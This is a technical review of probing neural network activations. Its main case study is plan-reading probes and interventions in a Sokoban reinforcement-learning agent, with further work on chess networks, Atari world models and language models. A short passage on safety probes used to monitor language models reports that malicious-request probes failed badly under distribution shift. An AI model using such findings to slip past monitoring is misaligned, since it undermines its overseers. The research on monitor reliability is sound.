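# Probing the Internal Representations of Small Reinforcement Learning Agents and Large Language Models

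## What a probe is and what scaling one involves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, usually called a "concept", from a neural network's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between taking in an input and producing an output. Researchers keep the network frozen and train only the probe. One probe might use a game-playing network's activations to predict which way the network will push a box several moves later. Another might use a language model's activations to predict whether the sentence the model has just processed is true.

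Some of the most detailed results come from small agents, networks that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with a reward) to act in a single environment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read plans from an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Researchers also routinely probe large language models, so the common opinion that probing "does not scale" to them is false if taken literally. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls safety probes a standard tool for monitoring models in real time, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Google's commercial models. Researchers don't yet know which properties probes can read reliably from a language model, and a plan or a belief may be much harder to read than a harmful request.

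### Making a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the word "probe" for its classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Others had trained classifiers on word vectors the year before, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

The procedure has barely changed since. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences, runs the frozen model on each, and saves the activations at one fixed place, say the tenth layer at the last word. Each saved vector is paired with a label, "past" or "present", which is treated as the correct answer. A fitting procedure adjusts the probe's weights until it predicts the labels well. The researcher then tests the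 probe on sentences that weren't used in the fitting and reports its score on those. Belinkov adds that this score depends on the network, the data that trained the network, the probe and the probe's own data, so an accuracy of 87.8% means little without something to compare it with.

The simplest probe is linear. For an activation vector $h$ and each possible class $k$, it computes a score called a logit:

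$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The probe predicts the class with the highest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises $e$ to each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results (the softmax function).

In a toy example, a network has two activations and a probe has three classes for a box's next push: left, right or never. The current activation vector is $h = (2, 1)$.

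| Class | $w_k$ | $b_k$ | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 3 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 | 0.786 |
| Right | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.039 |
| Never | (0.5, −1) | 1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | 0.175 |

The probe predicts "left". If the activations had been (−1, 2), the same weights would have given scores of −2.5, 3.5 and −1.5, and the probe would have predicted "right". During fitting, the penalty for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. If the label for (2, 1) is "left", the penalty is 0.24. If it is "never", the penalty is 1.74, and the procedure moves $w_{never}$ a little towards (2, 1) and $w_{left}$ a little away from it. Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

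"Linear" refers to the shape of the boundaries between classes. In the example, "left" scores higher than "never" wherever $h_1 + 0.5h_2 > 1$, and the boundary of that region is a straight line. With thousands of activations, the line becomes a flat surface in thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic stays the same.

### Two kinds of network

The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory, called the cell state, from each step to the next. It sees a board of 8 by 8 squares and moves in one of four directions. Each of its three layers has a cell state of 8 × 8 × 32 numbers, for a total of 6,144 at every step. Bush and colleagues guessed that the 32 numbers at each position in a layer would relate to the matching square of the board, so their smallest probe takes 32 numbers as input and predicts one of five classes, which requires 160 weights.

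A large language model is usually a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

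The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP step transforms each token's vector on its own. Each token therefore has a residual stream vector that can be read after every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model that Wu and Wei probe, each vector has 3,584 entries and there are 28 layers. That makes about 100,000 numbers per token and about 100 million for a text of a thousand tokens. None of these numbers corresponds to a square on a board. The model also has far more possible outputs than the agent, since it picks its next token from a vocabulary of many thousands and the agent picks from four moves.

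### When the probe does the work itself

A linear probe cannot detect every concept that can be computed from a network's activations. Suppose a concept is present when two activations have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent when their signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs. An MLP probe, which has one or more hidden layers, can separate them with two hidden units that compute $\max(0, h_1 + h_2)$ and $\max(0, -h_1 - h_2)$. Their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Because the probe itself computes the comparison between signs, its perfect score does not show that the network makes it too.

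Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, so its accuracy reflects the probe rather than the activations. They proposed control tasks as a remedy. In one of their real tasks, part-of-speech tagging, a probe marks each word with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can score well only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

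On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely more accurate on real tags but much better at memorizing random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy on real tags at 97.2% and lowered accuracy on random tags to 80.6%, so limiting the probe's size helps. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

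A simpler safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input instead of the activations. Bush and colleagues did this with the Sokoban board. If the board alone had supported equally good predictions, the agent's activations would have added nothing. For text, the equivalent is a classifier trained only on the words. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, scored 99.6% on data like their training data but 29.5% on an unfamiliar set called HarmBench. The paper therefore compares the probes with a simple classifier based on short runs of words. Untrained networks are another useful baseline, because a probe can score well on activations that no training has shaped. Alain and Bengio found that in a handwritten-digit network with random weights, probe error fell from 8% to 2% between the input and the later layers.

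None of this settled the argument about probe size. Belinkov reports the opposite view, from Pimentel and colleagues, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That is correct, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what the network has already worked out, since the raw input also holds all of the information. Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that looked highly selective by other measures and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags. The paper concluded that activations may hold the information needed to predict labels even when the labels are random. Belinkov also doubted whether a method built on memorising words would carry over to properties of whole sentences.

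Current work still uses shuffled labels as a control but changes how they are shuffled. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct an answer when researchers patch it into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, its control probes stayed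 between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. Wu and Wei instead build the safeguard into the data by using pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as one that says a man served in the United States Army and one that says he served in the Marine Corps.

Barez and colleagues recommend standards drawn largely from the older criticism: reporting a control, using the least expressive probe that suffices, examining the trend across layers as well as the best layer, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and data splits. They also recommend testing whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, which no control task does.

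### Information that the network never uses

A probe can pass every check above and still detect information that does not affect the network's behaviour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet probes recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started a network of the same type from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy was about 61%.

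*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) fitted a linear probe to a language model's final layer on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. The probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the correct value was still in the final layer's activations even though the model did not output it.

Philosophers make the same distinction in more general terms. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in producing that behaviour. A street map, for example, carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but people don't use that information to navigate. Probe accuracy bears on the first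 condition. Evidence for the others requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

A successful probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of component features. They ranked the features once by how strongly a truth probe weights them and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

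A company can use a probe as an alarm for dangerous requests even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, as long as the alarm goes off at the right times. But a claim that a model is planning or lying is a claim about what drives its behaviour, so it needs stronger evidence that the model uses that information.

### Six claims in one

If "scale" means the number of parameters, the evidence suggests that probes work better at larger scale, contrary to common opinion. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) probed 25 models on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14m and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and size was the best predictor of success. Wu and Wei found the same for true and false statements. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 at half a billion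 parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion, or by about 14% with each doubling.

So the objection must be about something other than size. People who make it mean at least six different things, each of which could be true even if the others are false.

**Some concepts lack ready labels.** For the Sokoban agent, a researcher lets the episode finish and notes which way the box went. Labels are just as easy to get for a language model when the concept has a public answer, and large models need few of them. In Wu and Wei's fits, the 72-billion-parameter model needed 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best error, while the smallest model needed 8,200. Sycophancy is harder to label. In each of Wu and Wei's sycophancy examples, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the label records whether the claim is false. It doesn't record whether a model agrees in order to please, and no database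 holds that answer.

**Researchers don't know in advance where a language model represents a concept.** The small agent's memory has a position for each square of the board, which tells researchers where to probe. In a transformer, they choose a place by convention or by search. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probes the last token of the prompt and, for one model, also the average over all the tokens. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a few formatting tokens before and after the model's reasoning, at three layers. Both would miss a concept that is represented elsewhere or spread over many tokens, so a low score would not show that the model lacks the concept.

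A probe relies on a direction in activation space keeping the meaning it had in the training data. The fall from 99.6% to 29.5% on malicious requests happened because that meaning changed under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a probe and the data it meets in use. The small agent faces a much narrower range of situations, but distribution shift can still affect it.

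**The model may not use the information the probe detects.** This problem, discussed in the previous pages, applies to small agents as much as to large models. But a convincing intervention is harder in larger models, because a language model may hold the same information in several places and keep working when researchers remove one copy.

Running a probe takes little computation. Even the larger of Wu and Wei's two designs, which reads every layer at every token, has only 100,352 weights on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, or about one for every 70,000 model parameters. Most of the effort goes into labelling data and repeating the work, because each new model needs a new probe.

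Fitting a probe requires a model's activations, but customers who use a model through a company's interface normally receive only text. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) notes that interventions also require access to a model's internals. The developers of closed models have this access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

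## Reading plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues used an 8 by 8 version with four boxes and four targets. Their agent receives the board as a grid of seven square types, such as wall, bare floor and box on a target, and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. It gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, and it loses 0.01 points at every step.

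The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design Guez and colleagues published in 2019. Unlike the board-game program AlphaZero, it is "model-free", meaning that it has no built-in simulator of the game, and it has no built-in procedure for searching through possible moves. Even so, DRC agents solve more levels when researchers keep them from moving for the first few steps. Planning would explain this, but so might many learned habits that work better with more computation. Bush and colleagues looked inside the network to find out which explanation was right. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

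### A memory shaped like the board

The agent's three layers are ConvLSTMs. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board that researchers call a channel. One run through the three layers in order is a "tick". The agent runs three ticks before each move, so a move takes nine layer updates. A shortcut also passes a summary of the whole board to every square.

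Bush and colleagues trained the agent for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 97.3% of levels it had not trained on.

### Labels from finished episodes

They guessed that an agent planning in this game would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both concepts have five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

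The labels come from replaying a finished episode. Suppose the agent pushes a box right from square A to B, right to C, and later up to D, where it stays. At the start of the episode, the box label is "right" for A, "right" for B, "up" for C and "never" for D. Once the box has left A, the label for A changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box off A. A short program can compute these labels from the record of moves, with no human judgement.

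It also produces about 6.8 million training labels per concept, since the 3,000 training episodes gave 106,600 board positions of 64 squares each. Another 1,000 episodes, on separate levels, gave 25,700 positions for testing. Consecutive positions differ by a single move, so the examples are far from independent, but few probing studies of any network have this much data.

The labels record what the agent did, which may not be what it was planning at the time. If the activations encode one route at the second step and the agent later takes another, a probe that correctly decodes the early route counts as wrong. Bush and colleagues suspect that many apparent errors are of this kind, because the mistakes in decoded plans almost always disappear later in the episode. That is plausible, but a probe that decodes poorly in the early steps would produce much the same pattern.

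### What 160 weights can read

Bush and colleagues' smallest probe, which they call 1x1, has 32 × 5 = 160 weights and no bias term. It uses the same weights on all 64 squares. The 3x3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer, five times each from different random starts. As a baseline, they trained 1x1 and 3x3 probes on the raw board.

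Accuracy would be a poor way to score these probes. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the true cases that it finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

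For boxes pushed up, the 1x1 probe on layer 2 has a precision of 0.905, a recall of 0.920 and an F1 of 0.913. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes. A probe that always predicts "never" scores zero on four of them, so its macro F1 is below 0.2. The 1x1 baseline performs similarly on the box concept, with an F1 of 0.963 for "never" and zero for up, down and left.

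Averaging the per-class scores that Bush and colleagues list gives these macro F1 values:

| Probe input | Agent direction, 1x1 | Agent direction, 3x3 | Box direction, 1x1 | Box direction, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.226 | 0.462 | 0.254 | 0.523 |
| Layer 1 | 0.802 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
| Layer 2 | 0.856 | 0.889 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Layer 3 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.939 |

Probes predict the routes much better from the activations than from the raw board. The raw-board baseline is limited because it sees only a small patch of the board, while the activations at a square can carry information from anywhere on it. A big enough network trained on the whole board could presumably predict the routes too, but only by working out the puzzle. A probe with 160 weights can't do that, so the agent must have already worked out the puzzle.

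Reading a wider patch roughly doubles the baseline's score but improves the scores of probes on the activations much less, by only 0.012 for boxes in layer 2. Widening the patch further, to 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 squares, adds little. Bush and colleagues conclude that the part of the agent's memory corresponding to each square stores what the agent will do there.

They also checked whether the network might encode only whether the agent will visit a square, in which case the probe's directions would be guesses. Probes for this simpler yes-or-no concept scored only slightly higher than probes for the full concept, even though the task is much easier, so the network does seem to encode the directions.

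### Watching a plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. The probe's training did not require this, because the probe predicts each square separately.

Next they held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. In all three layers, the decoded plans matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the ticks. The drawings suggest that the plans develop as routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard technique in which a program works from both ends of a problem at once. Sometimes a longer route replaces a short one that is impossible because the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it. In other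 levels, two boxes start with routes to the same target, and the agent then reroutes one of them.

Most of this evidence consists of chosen examples, but one experiment was quantitative. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. If the agent searches backward from the end of the corridor, it should need more ticks for longer corridors. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra steps when the corridor length was 2, but needed two extra steps to do so at length 10 and three at length 14.

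The probes also gave sensible readings on boards unlike any in the training data. They decoded connected routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels where the researchers had removed the agent. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. These results suggest that the probed directions keep their meaning under some large changes to the board, although nobody measured how often.

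### Changing the plan

To test whether the decoded plan affects what the agent does, Bush and colleagues used the probe's own weights to edit the agent's memory. To make the memory at square $(x, y)$ look more like class $k$, they added that class's weight vector to the 32 numbers there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Adding $w_k$ to the activations $g$ always raises the score of class $k$, from $w_k \cdot g$ to $w_k \cdot g + \|w_k\|^2$. In the toy example from the previous section, the activations were (2, 1), and the probe predicted "left" with a score of 2.5 against −0.5 for "right". Adding the "right" vector, (−1, 1), changes the activations to (1, 2). "Right" now scores 1.5 and "left" 0.5, so the probe predicts "right". This change in the probe's prediction follows from arithmetic alone, and the experiment tests whether the agent's behaviour changes as well.

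For this, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels, making each set from 25 designs rotated and reflected in eight ways. In the first set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the second, it can push one of the boxes to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length.

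| Layer | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The evidence is strong for agent routes in every layer but weaker for box routes in layer 1, where random vectors succeeded more than half as often as the real ones. Success rates for random vectors are also surprisingly high in general and vary enormously between the five vectors. Perhaps any large enough disturbance along the short route can steer the agent away from it, whatever the disturbance means. When Bush and colleagues dropped the "never" part and kept only the direction vector, success fell much further for agent routes than for box routes, so much of the effect on walking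 comes from marking squares as places to avoid.

Even in a small network, the best layer for decoding a plan can differ from the best layer for changing it. In this agent, box directions were easiest to decode from layer 2 but easiest to change in layer 3. In a version with nine layers and one tick per move, box plans were slightly easier to decode from layer 8 than from layer 6, but interventions worked far better in layer 6.

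All of these interventions made the agent play worse, which may be easy to do to any network. So Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better. They built 200 more blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. Adding a probe vector at the corridor entrance, or at the box beside it, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. A random disturbance is much less likely to do that, so this is the most convincing of the experiments, although the success rate depended heavily on the layer and the strength of the edit.

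The last piece of evidence comes from the agent's training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million steps, up to 50 million, and trained new probes for each copy. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy could solve only when they held it still for five steps. Copies with more readable plans gained more from the extra time, as one would expect if the agent uses the time to improve the plan. But many abilities grow early in training, and two of them can rise together without one causing the other, so this evidence is weaker than the interventions.

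### What later work confirmed and corrected

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI studied their own DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The agent had the same three layers and three ticks, 1.29 million parameters, and about eight times as much training. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which confirmed that probes can read box routes far ahead. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses points, and it seems to do this to gain computing time. The plans decoded by the probe were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster during them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

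Their causal test was harder than the one in the hand-built levels. It used about 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels, where adding the plain weight vector did not work. Instead they made the smallest change that raised a class's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector and $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the class. They also set the scores of the other classes to zero. With the box probe, the agent's action changed as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the level. Some of the failures therefore occurred because the agent did not make a push that would have ruined the level. With the agent-direction probe, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

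Bush and colleagues found the opposite, that the agent's own route was easier to change. The levels probably account for much of the difference. In the hand-built levels, the agent walks freely to a distant region, so its walking route matters by itself. In ordinary levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and the box plan largely determines where it must stand. The tests also differ in whether they measure a change to a whole route or to a single action.

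Other probes on the same agent show an even clearer gap between predicting its behavior and changing it. A probe that predicted which box the agent would move next reached an F1 of 74.2%, but using it to edit the activations changed the agent's actions as intended only 5.5% of the time.

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went beyond probes to study the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels of the same agent's hidden state, an array that each layer computes from its cell state and passes on, and found that single channels hold the plan. For example, one channel is active wherever the agent will push a box down, and another wherever it will push a box right. Twenty channels track boxes, ten track the agent and 29 combine several directions. To check this grouping, the researchers repeatedly wiped what these 59 channels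 carried over from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The weights also show how the plan grows, confirming the two-ended search that Bush and colleagues had inferred from drawings. Some weights respond to boxes and targets on the board and start short pieces of route beside them. Others copy activity from each square to the next, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The activity turns negative at walls, and the same weights carry the negative values back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route remains. When the researchers blocked the negative values at a wall in one test level, the agent's plan ran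 straight through the wall. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other agents they had trained from different random starts.

This account corrects the earlier probe results. Many channels are offset by a square or two from the part of the board they describe, so a 1x1 probe reads from slightly the wrong place. If the agent that Bush and colleagues studied has similar offsets, they could explain why 3x3 probes did somewhat better. The network can also store a near-term push and a later one for the same square in separate channels, but the probed concept covers only the next push. The cell state, which Bush and colleagues probed, mattered less than the hidden state in this agent. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level.

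Taufeeque and colleagues conclude more broadly that the earlier probes found a representation that was "predictive, not causal", because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their results support this for the agent's own direction, where editing the channels directly changed the action as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% using the probe. For boxes, the success rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error, so the box probe had found something very close to the real mechanism, though it represented it less cleanly.

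Researchers have not settled whether this process should be called "search". Bush and colleagues argue that it should, because the agent appears to evaluate routes and replace bad ones. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find a value for each competing plan, but this failed, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The circuit analysis suggests an answer in between, in which routes compete but the agent usually picks the one that connects box and target first. The researchers got the agent to choose a path of 13 squares over one of 7 by planting two half-finished routes in its memory.

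### Why it worked here

Bush and colleagues used the rules of Sokoban to decide what to probe for. The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so they probed for how the agent enters a square and how a box leaves it. Probes for how the agent leaves a square and how a box enters it did somewhat worse. The researchers also tried another reasonable approach, training probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action at each step from one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights each, 64 times as many as the 1x1 probe, but barely outperformed probes trained on the raw board. The agent's plan is organised by place rather than by time, so someone who had only tried probing for future actions might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

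Labels took almost no work to produce, so such wrong guesses wasted little effort. Each new concept needed only a new rule for labelling the same record of moves, and each saved copy of the agent could produce its own training data by playing more levels. The labels also recorded facts about the game, such as which way a box went, so they didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of what the agent intended at a given step.

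Because the agent's memory is laid out like the board, Bush and colleagues knew which 32 of a layer's 2,048 activations to read for a given square and could train one small probe on examples from the whole board. The layout also let them edit the plan at a single square and leave the others alone. They list this spatial layout among their assumptions, along with linear encoding, and expect that it won't hold for every agent. Without this layout, a probe would have to read all of a layer's activations at once.

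## Other small agents, and where probing them fails

The Sokoban agent was small, its memory had the shape of the board, and researchers could use the game's rules to choose which concepts to probe for. Any of these might explain why probing worked so well. Researchers have probed other game-playing networks that have only some of these advantages.

### Larger networks on a chessboard

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so its network might not have represented any human chess concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this with probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). They took many concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and threats, and wrote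 116 more, including forks and pins. A program computed each concept's value for up to 100,000 training positions from human games.

Each linear probe took as input all 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations from one layer of the network. To limit overfitting, the researchers added a penalty on large weights that pushes most weights to zero. They scored numerical concepts with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, $R^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers in well-trained networks. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead. But a few concepts, many of them about pawns, scored close to zero in every layer.

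Some of these probes may fail even though the network represents the concept. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active wherever the opponent's queen can be captured. A probe with few non-zero weights would learn only the squares where this happens often and would miss the rest. The Sokoban probes avoided this problem by using the same weights on every square.

McGrath and colleagues measured only correlations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, also used interventions. They studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, without the engine's search. The network has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as FAR.AI's Sokoban agent and about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It is a transformer whose tokens are the 64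 squares of the board.

The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles with a known best line and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. They then tried to predict the third move in each line, which is the player's follow-up after the opponent's reply. Their probe gives each square $y$ a score by comparing its activations with those at $t_1$, the square where the first move lands:

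$$s_y = h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

We fit the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ to data, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. It correctly predicted where the third move lands 92% of the time, compared with 15% when applied to a copy of Leela with random weights.

Leela also uses this information. The researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the unrelated squares reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average.

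The puzzles were not typical positions, however. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker for the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. Accuracy was lower for later moves, and by the seventh it was low but still better than for a random network. The attention head that carried most of the look-ahead information in one type of puzzle mattered much less in others.

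### Atari games and world models

Researchers began testing probes on Atari games early because the console's memory stores the exact position of every object, which provides labels without manual annotation. In 2019, Anand and colleagues used these labels to check what networks had learned from the screen. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same approach to two world models, which are networks that learn to predict a game's next frame so that an agent can practise on the predictions. IRIS compresses each frame into a 4 by 4 grid of tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next frame's tokens. DIAMOND produces the next frame by removing noise from an image in steps.

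Zhang trained linear and MLP probes on 10,000 frames from each of two games, Breakout and Pong. The table gives $R^2$ at the best layer for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks.

| Variable | Raw pixels (linear) | IRIS linear | IRIS MLP | DIAMOND linear | DIAMOND MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
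| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the best layers, MLP probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so both models encode these variables almost linearly there. A linear probe does just as well on the raw pixels for the paddle and score, so those results are weak evidence about the models. The ball results are more informative, but a probe on IRIS's image compressor already scores 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Looking only at the best layer can also hide a lot of variation. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while an MLP probe scored 0.91. Using only a linear probe there might have led to the conclusion that the layer no longer encoded the ball's position.

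Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, which Zhang takes as confirmation that the model uses these directions. This is weak evidence, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and measured how much the predictions changed but not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

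### A partner's goal

Unlike the ball, another agent's goal is not visible on the screen. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reported that a linear decoder applied to an agent's hidden layers could predict which landmark each of the agent's partners was heading for. Cao (2026) studied the same question in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, using a network modelled on the Sokoban agent. Cao's work is an informal blog post about a small project, so its numbers are suggestive at best.

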